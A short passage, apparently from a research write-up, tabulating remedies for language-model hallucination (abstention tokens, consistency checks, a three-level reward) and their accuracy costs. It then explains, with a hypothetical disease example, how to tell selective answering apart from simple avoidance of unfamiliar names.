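| "I don't know" token | No set of invented entities | From no correct answers lost on TriviaQA to 42% lost on PopQA |
| Two answers and a consistency check | SimpleQA only, where questions have answers | Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points with no rubric stated |
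| Fixed three-level reward, as studied in *KARL* | Questions with a known answer | Could prevent gains in accuracy or reduce it |

A test of any of these remedies on unanswerable questions should compare the same model before and after the change. Suppose training cuts fabrication about invented diseases from 60% to 20%, while correct answers about rare real diseases fall from 40% to 38%. The model would have become much more selective about which questions it answers. If correct answers fell to 10% instead, it would mostly have learned to avoid unfamiliar names.
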